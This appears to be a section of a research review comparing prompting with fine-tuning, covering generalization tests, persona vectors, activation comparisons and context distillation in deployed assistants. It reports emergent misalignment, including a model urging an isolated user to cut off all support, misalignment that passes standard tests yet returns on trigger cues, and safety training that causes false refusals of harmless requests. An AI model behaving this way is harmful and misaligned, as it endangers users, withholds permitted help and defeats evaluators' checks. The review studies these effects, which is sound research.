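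### The same facts in context and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as fine-tuning data or in its context. They then tested generalization by asking about things the facts implied. The model could not have learned the facts in pre-training because they were invented.

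One dataset came from Berglund and colleagues' work on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. It contains 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the model must supply the name when given the description. The researchers built the other datasets from nonsense words. In one, the model is given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and must choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, it is given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and must infer that all troff are yomp.

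The largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but invented names. Dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes" and warm-blooded becomes "rony". The facts are spread over 2,200 short articles, so the model may have to combine statements from different places. For some categories, the articles give only the parent category, and the model must infer the rest.

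To test learning from context, the researchers put the whole dataset in the prompt and told the model to use it. For the largest datasets, they used only a random eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer contexts. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, without showing the model the options.

| Material | Conclusion tested | After fine-tuning | In context |
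|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Name from description | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons | Reversed comparison | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Logical consequence | Somewhat above chance | Much higher |
| Invented categories | Reversals and syllogisms | Above chance on reversals | Higher |
| Invented categories | Facts about barely described categories | Poor | Barely better |

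The result for celebrities is the most dramatic, but it may exaggerate how little the model learned. Random guessing among the four names would score 25 percent. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always preferred names that had ended sentences in training, and the correct names never had. This preference could hide some knowledge of who directed what, but it is still something the model learned from training and not from the same text in context.

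Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in the dataset of categories, where other facts pointed the same way. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles also learns that eagles have wings, which is further evidence that eagles are birds. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the in-context score fell considerably. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than context on some tests, including syllogisms. The advantage of context therefore depends on how well the model can reason about what it reads.

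Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching a model a procedure, a made-up version of calculus with rules such as replacing "sin" with "meep". With only a few examples, the model did better when it saw them in context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples improved the fine-tuned model but made little difference when the examples were in context. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with examples of assistant answers.

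These results count against a learning match. Given the same facts, the model reached conclusions from its context that it did not reach from training. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the prompted model was instructed to use the documents and the fine-tuned model saw each one many times. But both differences are normal for the two methods, and a developer deciding whether to put a statement of values in the prompt or in the training data would face them too.

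### Drawing the conclusions before training

Lampinen and colleagues improved generalization from fine-tuning by having a language model read the training data in context and write out what followed from it, then adding this text to the fine-tuning data. Some of the added text rephrased or reversed single sentences. To produce the rest, the model was given the entire dataset along with one document and listed everything it could infer by connecting them. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did far better than fine-tuning on the original facts, and on many tests it also did better than putting those facts in context.

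This closely resembles context distillation, except that Lampinen and colleagues kept the original documents in the training data and trained only on the written text, not on the probabilities of other possible words. Both methods help because the model works out a conclusion while it can read the facts, and training only has to store the conclusion. This helps explain why Kujanpää and colleagues had much more success distilling documents than training on the documents' text.

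It also means the remedy does not make training itself generalize like context. A developer could try the remedy on a page of values by asking a model prompted with that page what the values imply in thousands of situations. The experiments with invented facts do not show how the trained model would behave in a situation unlike any of these.

When the expanded documents stated the same fact in several ways, fine-tuning worked better if each sentence became a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an earlier sentence in a document makes a later rephrasing easy to predict, which leaves the model little to learn from it. Tan and colleagues gave the same explanation for inoculation prompting, in which a prompt that requests a bad trait reduces how much of the trait a model learns.

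### Learning a pattern from examples

Fine-tuning does better when the task is to learn a pattern rather than to draw conclusions from statements. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons conflicted partly because they were unfair. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and others fine-tuned for only one pass. They compared the two methods on artificial languages, which no model could have seen before. Each language is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. In one, a certain symbol becomes "9 8 7" half the time and "8 7" the other half.

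The experiments covered 18 open models and between 1 and 1,024 example strings, with the best settings found for in-context learning and for fine-tuning. A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to strings that obeyed the rules than to strings with a few symbols changed. The test compares probabilities within each model because they are hard to compare between a model with examples in its context and a fine-tuned one.

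Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and only some models came close to it by learning in context. The two methods did equally well on related languages with different rules, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the old one. The success of in-context learning also varied with the model and the symbols used, while fine-tuning worked reliably across both.

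Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a model ranks strings similarly when it learns from fine-tuning and from context. With few examples, when the model had only partly learned the language, the probabilities it gave to strings under the two methods correlated well. The correlation weakened as the number of examples grew and the model improved. A researcher who tested with only a few examples could therefore conclude that models learn alike from both methods.

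The languages have no meaning, so a model can't use its knowledge of the world or of logic. This may be why context lost the advantage over fine-tuning that it had with Lampinen and colleagues' facts, where the model could apply reasoning skills from pre-training to the statements in its context. A set of principles is more like those facts than like strings of digits, but a set of example conversations resembles both in some ways.

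### A common measure for both

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, do compare probabilities directly. For each method, they measure how many bits the new data save when the model predicts the answer to a later query. Making the correct answer twice as probable saves one bit. They prove that the average saving always has three parts:

E[Γ] = I(Q; Z) + D(P_Q ‖ p₀) − E[ D(P_Q|Z ‖ p_Z) ]

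Q is the answer to the query. Z is what the model retains from the data, either activations computed from its context or fine-tuned weights. P stands for the true probabilities, p₀ for the original model's predictions, p_Z for the predictions made using Z, and D for the KL divergence in bits.

The first term is the information about the answer that the model has stored. The second, called prior repair, is what the model can gain by correcting its general expectations, such as how often the answer is yes. The last term, the decoding loss, is the part of the possible saving the model misses by not making the best use of what it stored.

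Suppose that yes and no are equally common answers, but the original model gives yes a probability of 0.8 every time. The data determine each answer exactly. A model with the data in its context stores all of this information but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.9. A fine-tuned model might store less and use it perfectly:

| | In context | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 1.00 bits | 0.85 bits |
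| Prior repair | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Decoding loss | −0.15 | 0 |
| Total saving | 1.17 bits | 1.17 bits |

The two models save the same number of bits in different ways. They could also fail on different queries, since that number is an average.

Chlon and Huang describe their result as a single law that unifies in-context learning and fine-tuning. The law gives a common way to measure the two, but it doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. The proof rearranges logarithms and holds for any model and any task. The paper applies the same measure to decision trees and to a statistical method for interpolating between data points, neither of which works like a language model. Chlon and Huang also say that in-context learning and fine-tuning write information differently. A transformer's context acts like a weight change recalculated for every query, as in Dherin and colleagues' theorem, while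 fine-tuning makes one fixed change.

The terms are still useful for finding where the methods differ. Prior repair explains how a context can help even if it contains no information about the query, which may be part of why Ichihara and colleagues' student models learned so much from unrelated solutions. The decoding loss shows when a model fails to use its context. In tests on GPT-2 with passages short enough to fit in its context, fine-tuning on the passages saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than putting them in the context did. The context contained the full passages, so GPT-2 must have used it poorly.

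Chlon and Huang also prove a lower limit on how closely a distilled student can match its teacher. If the teacher's answers to a set of questions contain 100 bits of information about its context, and the student has stored only 60, then the student's divergence from the teacher over those questions must total at least 40 bits. This limit matters for very small adapters or very long documents, but hardly matters for a page of values. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 contain at most 16,000 bits, while an adapter with a million 16-bit weights can store 16 million. If a student fails to behave like a model with such a page in its context, lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason.

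### Bad examples that spread

Most of these experiments concern facts and patterns. The closest comparison for values comes from emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads from narrow examples to unrelated questions. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues later reported that bad examples in the context can also cause it.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens. They put eight examples of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, into a model's context and then asked it 64 mostly unrelated questions. In one version, the advice appeared as the assistant's answers to earlier requests, followed by a space for its next answer. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten sets of examples.

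On Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the advice as the assistant's own answers raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for advice about money and 31.6 for advice about sports. When the advice appeared in documents instead, the rate stayed below 1 percent. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, health or physical risk. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all outside support to force an adjustment.

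Further tests showed that the model gave misaligned answers only when it treated the advice as behavior to continue. When the researchers labeled the question-and-answer pairs as bad examples, the model gave no misaligned answers. When they told it to continue in the style of the documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 68 percent. The same instruction with safe advice of equal length produced no misalignment.

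The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed gaps of 11 to 13 points, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several smaller open models were also unaffected, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. When told to continue the pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers to 35 percent of questions if the financial advice came from its own earlier turns, but to under 2 percent if the advice came from a software tool. Gemini followed the pattern in both cases.

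The difference between answers and documents fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model infers what kind of character it is playing. An assistant's own reckless answers are evidence that it is reckless, but a quotation from someone else is not. Fine-tuning on bad answers provides the same kind of evidence, so under this account the bad behavior should spread to unrelated questions whether the answers are in the context or the training data. But Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would also explain their results, since a model told to continue a harmful pattern will give harmful answers.

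It is still unknown whether the same model generalizes equally from bad examples in its context and in its fine-tuning data, because the study did no fine-tuning. Two results hint at a difference. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a Qwen model on dangerous sports advice, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given the right prompt. A closely related Qwen model was unaffected by such advice in its context. But the model versions differ, and fine-tuning used many more examples, so the models that were unaffected may just have needed stronger evidence.

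The two forms also differ in how easily developers can undo them. When Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell from between 40 and 56 percent to zero. Removing the examples would remove their influence entirely. After fine-tuning, the influence can persist undetected. *Conditional misalignment* examined two common remedies besides inoculation: mixing the bad data with a larger amount of good data, and training on good data afterward. The resulting models could pass standard tests but misbehaved again when the test questions contained cues from the original training.

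## Whether prompted and trained behavior look alike inside the model

Models often draw different conclusions from a text when it is in their context than when they are trained on it. Behavioral tests can't show whether this comes from different mechanisms or from details such as how researchers laid out the text, so some researchers have compared activations. They have found that fine-tuning can move a model along the same trait directions as a prompt, but also that prompted and fine-tuned models with equal scores can have quite differently organized layers. The first finding comes mostly from work on personality and the second from work on classification and exam questions, so the two don't directly conflict.

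### Similarity scores and interventions

The simplest way to compare two activation vectors, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so it can't show that one model has moved twice as far as another. Researchers use the projection a·v to measure how far an activation a lies along a trait direction v. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes this projection while a model plays games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to share.

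Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two models over a whole set of texts. Each model gives a table of activations, X or Y, with one row per text. After subtracting each table's average row, the simplest version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Two models might both place two recipes near each other and a legal contract far away, even though their vectors point in unrelated directions. Rotating one model's activations does not change the score, which avoids a problem that Klabunde and colleagues raised.

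All of these measures are correlational, and an activation can change along with a behavior without causing it. Steering is a causal test because it adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + cv, and changes nothing else. If adding the direction makes the model share less money and subtracting it makes the model share more, the direction influences the choice. But this doesn't show that a prompt or a round of training worked through that direction, because steering can change a behavior regardless of what produced it.

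### Trait directions from contrasting prompts

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted trait directions from pairs of opposing prompts. One prompt asks for the trait and the other discourages it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the example of "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The model answers questions under both prompts, and the persona vector at each layer is the difference between the average activations:

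v = mean(with the trait) − mean(without the trait)

If answers with the trait average (4, 1) and answers without it average (1, 1), then v is (3, 0). Whatever the two sets of answers have in common cancels out.

A prompted model moves along such a vector almost by definition, because the vector comes from prompted answers. Fine-tuned models do so too, which is more informative. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Chen, Arditi and colleagues' vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts caused by fine-tuning on narrow data. The vectors also gave some control over those shifts, since adding one induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared a model that fine-tuning had made misaligned with the original, and found that the feature that differed most was a direction associated with toxic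 characters.

Beckmann and Butlin explain how a change in weights could have the same effect as steering. A small adapter can learn to add the same vector b to the activations for every input. If b is a multiple of the persona vector v, fine-tuning is the same as steering. Mazzawi and colleagues used an average activation difference as part of their approximate replacement for a prompt, so prompting and fine-tuning might both amount to adding roughly the same vector.

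Prompting probably does more than add a constant vector. In Woo and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of having examples in the context depended on the token being processed, so a constant vector could not reproduce that part. Those were classification tasks, though, such as sorting news articles, and a constant vector may come closer to reproducing rudeness.

A prompt and fine-tuning could also move a model in similar directions because characters vary in only a few ways. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Ignoring the sign, the average cosine between two random directions is about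 0.01 in 4,000 dimensions but 0.42 in four. So a prompt and a training set that both change a model's character are likely to overlap somewhat even when the characters are unrelated. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also found that their vectors for different traits shifted together during fine-tuning. A convincing match between prompting and fine-tuning would therefore have to be closer for the same trait than for different traits.

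### What a similarity above 0.90 means

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, compared prompted and fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations showing high or low levels of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, with 10,000 conversations for each of the ten personalities. They then gave questions from a personality questionnaire to the fine-tuned models and to the original model with a personality prompt. The cosine similarity between the prompted and fine-tuned models' activations stayed above 0.90 at every layer, which they take as strong alignment.

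The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the activations would have been anyway. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) note in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that earlier studies found language models' token vectors crowded into narrow cones. Vectors in a narrow cone have a high cosine similarity whatever the text is about. Suppose that a prompt and fine-tuning change the same activation in completely different ways:

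| Model | Activation | Change from original | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0, 0) | none | 1.00 |
| Prompted | (10, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | (10, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 0.96 |

The prompted and fine-tuned activations have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the changes that prompting and fine-tuning make to the activations are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.

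The most obvious baseline is the similarity between the fine-tuned model and the unprompted original. Sun and colleagues plot it and report that it falls steadily through the layers, with larger drops after layer 16 for some traits, but they don't state the values. If it fell to 0.60, a similarity of 0.90 when the original is prompted would mean the prompt had closed most of the gap. If it fell only to 0.92, the prompt might not have brought the models any closer.

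Another baseline would be to compare a model prompted for one trait with a model trained for a different one, such as a model told to be shy and one trained to be outgoing. This matters because the weight changes from training on the ten personalities partly overlap, with cosines above 0.3 between them. Sun and colleagues attribute the overlap to a shared conversational style. Comparing two differently worded prompts for the same trait would show how high a similarity one could reasonably expect.

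Sun and colleagues also found no significant difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on grade-school math problems. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning adds a constant vector, which would change the activations on math problems too. If the personality prompt also had little effect on activations there, that would be better evidence of a match than the similarity on the questionnaire, because it would show that both methods act on the same kinds of input.

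### Trait directions early in pre-training

Persona vectors seem to exist long before anyone trains a model to be an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four of them in 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pre-training. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex as either harmful or harmless and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbor's lost wallet. Another model scored the continuations, and the researchers used only coherent ones that showed the intended trait.

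Vectors extracted after only 0.22 percent of pre-training were usable, and vectors from early versions of the model could also steer the finished assistant. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The general pattern also held for Apertus-8B, which had different training data.

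The result supports Marks and colleagues' view that assistant training selects among characters the model can already play. Prompting and fine-tuning could both use directions that pre-training created. But the study tested whether those directions still work in the finished assistant, and they could work even if fine-tuning changed the assistant's behavior through a different mechanism.

The study also shows that steering can be imprecise. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training. That is far above chance, but only about 9 percent of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Since such a vector can still bring out the trait, a prompt and fine-tuning could use noticeably different directions and both pass a steering test. The way researchers elicited a trait also affected which aspects of it the vector captured.

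### Prompts and fine-tuning in different layers

Doimo and colleagues looked at the whole arrangement of a model's activations instead of a single direction. They gave several models multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. In one condition, the prompt included five solved examples. In another, they fine-tuned the model until it was about as accurate as it had been with the examples. They recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, grouped questions whose activations were close together, and measured how well the groups matched the subjects or the answer letters A to D. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

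| Model | Subjects, early layers, five examples | Answers, late layers, five examples | Answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |

With examples in the context, the early layers grouped questions by subject. In Llama3-8b, 75 of the 77 groups were mostly questions from one subject, and related subjects such as chemistry and physics were close together. Without examples, the score for grouping by subject stayed below 0.27, and the early layers of the fine-tuned model were similarly mixed. Fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, where it grouped questions by answer letter. *Representational de-collapse* likewise finds that fine-tuning collapses activations along task labels, and that examples in the context can reverse the collapse.

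In the two smaller models, prompting and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy but different internal arrangements. This is the clearest evidence that an output match doesn't guarantee an internal match. However, part of the difference may come from the setup. If the solved examples came from the same subject as the question, every law question, for example, came after other law questions. The early layers may have sorted the questions by this surrounding text.

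The late layers of Llama3-70b, however, looked similar under both methods. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods' internal arrangements become more alike as models become more accurate. Most of the evidence for internal differences comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the much larger models that companies deploy.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, put a set of examples in a model's context and fine-tuned another copy on the same examples. They then compared the outputs of the attention layers while both copies answered new questions. The outputs were most alike near the first and last layers and differed most in the middle, where the researchers expected the model to process the examples as a whole. This does not necessarily conflict with the similarity above 0.90 that Sun and colleagues found, because Sun's group compared the activations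 that pass from layer to layer. Those activations accumulate everything computed so far, including much that any version of the model would share, while an attention layer's output contains only what that layer has just added.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs, without using correct answers in this step. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, with four examples, at judging whether a movie review is positive.

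| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Examples in context | 85.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2% |
| Training to match attention outputs | 82.7% |
| Matching, then ordinary fine-tuning | 90.4% |

A model's weights can therefore hold a useful approximation of the prompted computation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not produce it. The pattern was similar on most of the 12 benchmarks, though on advanced algebra the model did best with the examples in its context.

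The researchers also report that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost completely orthogonal to those from matching, and conclude that fine-tuning alone can't in practice reach the same solutions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each weight change spans only eight dimensions, and two random sets of eight dimensions in a 2,500-dimensional space overlap by about 0.3 percent. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random seeds might also barely overlap. Models that went through both kinds of training shared 39 percent of their span with the matched models, but they had started from those models.

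The most relevant test for context distillation is whether a student that has learned its teacher's probabilities also develops its teacher's activations. Mishra and colleagues trained students on the probabilities of a model prompted with examples, then compared the students' accuracy with that model's. On grade-school math, the student scored 36.1 percent and the prompted model 34.6 percent. On movie reviews, the student scored 55.9 percent and the prompted model 77.0 percent. A different student, trained on both the prompted model's answers and its attention outputs but not on its probabilities, scored 66.9 percent, although results varied widely between runs. These accuracy scores don't show whether the students' activations matched the prompted model's. *When Context Returns* measured a distilled student's activations, but compared them with and without the prompt, not with its teacher's.

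### Distance between fine-tuned models

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six "experts" from each of three models, once with system prompts and once with fine-tuning. The experts specialized in areas such as social, spatial and numerical thinking. The researchers used CKA to measure how much the activations of the six experts in each set differed from one another. The fine-tuned experts were further apart than the prompted ones in every case, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.8, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

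The ratio doesn't measure how far a prompted expert is from the fine-tuned expert in the same area. It also depends on how strongly the researchers trained the fine-tuned experts. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate would probably have brought those experts closer together, and a more forceful prompt might have moved the prompted ones farther apart.

The study mainly tested whether each expert's activations predicted activity in the matching brain regions of people who were listening to or reading text. Prompted and fine-tuned experts predicted it about equally well. Larger differences between fine-tuned experts did not improve the predictions. Adapters trained on pirate English and other odd styles differed from one another almost four times as much as the real experts did, but they did not match the expected regions. So the distance between activations is a poor guide to whether a model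 has changed meaningfully.

Which method worked better depended on the type of expert, though. The prompted spatial experts predicted activity in spatial regions well, while the fine-tuned spatial experts did no better than chance. For numerical experts, fine-tuning worked better than prompting. Sourati and colleagues infer that both methods amplify structure already present in a model trained only on text. If so, the two methods don't always amplify the same parts. But the prompts and the training texts also differed in content, which could produce this result without any difference in mechanism.

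### Role-play and the representation of truth

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible aether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such role-play also changes the model's internal representation of what is true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They applied it to claims now known to be false that a historical character would have believed. They scaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

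System prompts, examples in the context and ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers all produced convincing characters but barely moved these claims toward the true end of the scale. A fourth method, which started with a short constitution describing a character's voice and worldview, moved them further. A teacher model answered questions with the constitution in its context. The student learned to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trained on self-descriptions written in character. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, using false statements on harmful topics such as the denial of atrocities. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

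| Training | Shift toward "true" | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Distilled constitution | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The models trained on a constitution defended their false claims about as often as the misaligned models did, but their probe scores moved less than half as far. Two kinds of training can therefore produce similar behavior with different internal changes, so it is hard to say whether prompting resembles training in general. On this measure, a prompt resembles training on a few hundred in-character answers, and neither is much like training that makes a model broadly misaligned.

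Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning both lowered the probe scores of false claims, but lowered them less when the character would have believed the claim. The difference was about the same size for prompting (0.86) as for fine-tuning (0.93). This similarity is less informative than it looks, because the fine-tuned models also had the character's system prompt in their context during the test. The comparison was therefore between a prompt alone and a prompt plus training.

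Probe scores are correlational, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. They found that an individual claim's score helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would defend it, but the correlation was only 0.21. Beckmann and Butlin cite other work in which the truth direction followed the character a model was playing, so the result may also depend on the model or the probe.

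### One direction reached in two ways

These findings could all be correct if prompts and training activate the same trait directions through different computations. A prompt acts through attention, which brings information from the prompt to each new token. Training changes the weights, so the model can activate the same direction without a prompt. Later layers would then process the activation in the same way.

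This view fits Beckmann and Butlin's description of persona vectors as gateways that determine which of its existing abilities and associations a model uses. Steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction acts like a switch that later layers depend on. The view also explains how fine-tuned models could move along directions extracted from prompts even though their attention layers' outputs differ from a prompted model's.

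Doimo and colleagues' results fit less well, because the late layers of the smaller models differed, and those layers should come after the switch. But choosing an answer to an exam question is a skill rather than a character trait, and prompts and training might share directions for traits but not for skills. Even for traits, two models could behave alike when the switch is on but differ in what turns it on. For example, a prompted persona can fade over a long conversation, and training can tie a bad trait to particular cues.

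An experiment could test this view on a single trait, such as sycophancy:

1. Researchers prompt one copy of a model to be sycophantic, distill the same prompt into another copy, and fine-tune a third on ordinary examples of sycophancy. They adjust the strength of each method until all three copies are equally sycophantic on familiar questions.
2. They extract a persona vector from the original model using differently worded prompts, so that the prompted copy does not match the vector by construction.
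3. They run identical text through every copy, subtract the original model's activations, and compare the changes at each layer. Two wordings of the same prompt give an upper baseline, and a prompt for an unrelated trait gives a lower one.
4. They reset each copy's position along the persona vector to that of the original model and measure how much sycophancy remains, especially on unfamiliar questions.

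The last step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·u] u

where h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text and u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. This removes only the part of the change that lies along the vector. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector, as in ordinary steering, could instead cancel sycophancy that came from somewhere else.

If the reconciling view is right, the reset will remove most of the sycophancy from all three copies, while resetting an unrelated direction will not. The attention outputs in earlier layers will also differ between the prompted copy and the trained ones. If those outputs also match, prompting and training share more of their computation than the view implies. If sycophancy disappears from the prompted copy but survives in the trained ones, training must have produced it through some other direction. Mishra and colleagues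 have come closest to running this test. They changed how closely a trained model's activations matched a prompted model's and measured the effect on its answers, but their tasks were classification, science questions and mathematics.

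## Values distilled from prompts in deployed assistants

AI companies also use context distillation on assistants they release to the public, usually to make them handle harmful requests better or follow a written policy. They combine it with several other kinds of training.

### Llama 2's safety prompts

Meta describes an early case in *Llama 2* (2023). Its developers collected requests that people had written to provoke unsafe answers, put a short safety prompt such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of each, and had the model respond. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the safety prompt removed. Meta trained on sampled text, whereas the 2021 recipe had matched the teacher's probabilities.

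Software generated the safety prompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise". A second version tailored the prompt to the risk category that annotators had assigned to each request. For misinformation requests, for example, the prompt instructed the model to refute the false claim, supply evidence and point to other sources. Meta's reward model, trained to predict people's judgments of safety, scored answers higher with a general safety prompt than with none, and higher still with the tailored instructions.

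Meta's own example gives some reason for caution about the tailored instructions. A user asks for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. With the general prompt, the model refuses and adds that the landing was real. With the tailored instructions, it refuses and recommends fact-checking but gives no evidence about the moon landing.

Distilling a safety prompt could make answers to ordinary requests worse and lead to more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial requests. Even there, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague, generic warnings. Meta therefore used the reward model to score answers written with and without the safety prompt, and kept the answer written with the prompt only where it scored higher.

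Safety prompts helped most where the original answer had scored low, and could hurt where it had scored high. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because an unusually low score is partly bad luck, so a second attempt will tend to score higher even without a safety prompt. Comparing the prompted answers with a second unprompted answer to each request would show how much the prompt contributed.

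Meta acknowledges that its safety tuning sometimes makes the model refuse harmless requests. When trained on all of the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, but it refused a much larger share of 210 requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. These figures reflect safety training as a whole, but distilling only on adversarial requests might contribute by teaching the model to react to a word like "bomb" regardless of what the user wants. Similarly, one of Snell and colleagues' student models learned to recognize its inputs and mostly ignore the task labels.

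*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a newer version of this approach. A language model writes varied safety prompts, some describing a role and others an identity. The researchers then measure how often each prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one.

### Policies in the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Earlier methods used written policies only to label answers as good or bad, so a model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI instead trained on reasoning that refers to the policy itself:

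1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, they put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results.
4. The developers remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
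5. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the model's answers.

In one example, a user writes a question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The o1 model decodes it and finds a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model cites the policy against helping people break the law in its chain of thought, and refuses.

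OpenAI's method differs from most context distillation, including Snell and colleagues' addition experiment, because the student keeps the teacher's reasoning. OpenAI trains the model to write the relevant policy into its own context, and the answer then depends on that text much as it would on a system prompt. The model recalls the policy from its weights but may still apply it through in-context learning. If it misremembers the policy, it will reason from the wrong version.

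OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar safety problems. The comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because o1 also differed from those models in its reasoning ability and other training. The Chinese-language guide *LLMs之o3* reprints the introduction to OpenAI's full paper, which calls the data-generation step context distillation. The introduction also reports that, in ablations (experiments that leave out parts of the training), training on the filtered reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined its reasoning about safety.

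### Later uses of the method

OpenAI has continued to use this approach. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the open model gpt-oss-20b was trained with both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. For GPT-5, OpenAI mainly changed the reward. The new reward penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and favors helpful answers that comply with the policy, whereas the earlier one checked whether the model refused correctly.

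The supervised stage can have a large effect by itself. *STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned five open reasoning models on 1,000 examples of reasoning grounded in safety policies. Safety improved by 40.0 percent on average, and general reasoning declined by 1.1 percent. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. *Beyond SFT* (2025) nevertheless argues for moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

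*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticizes supervised training for giving reciting the rules as much importance as analyzing the request. A model could then reduce its loss by memorizing the policy without getting better at applying it. Other researchers found that referring to long safety codes improved harmlessness inconsistently and made models less helpful, while simple codes with worked cases generalized better.

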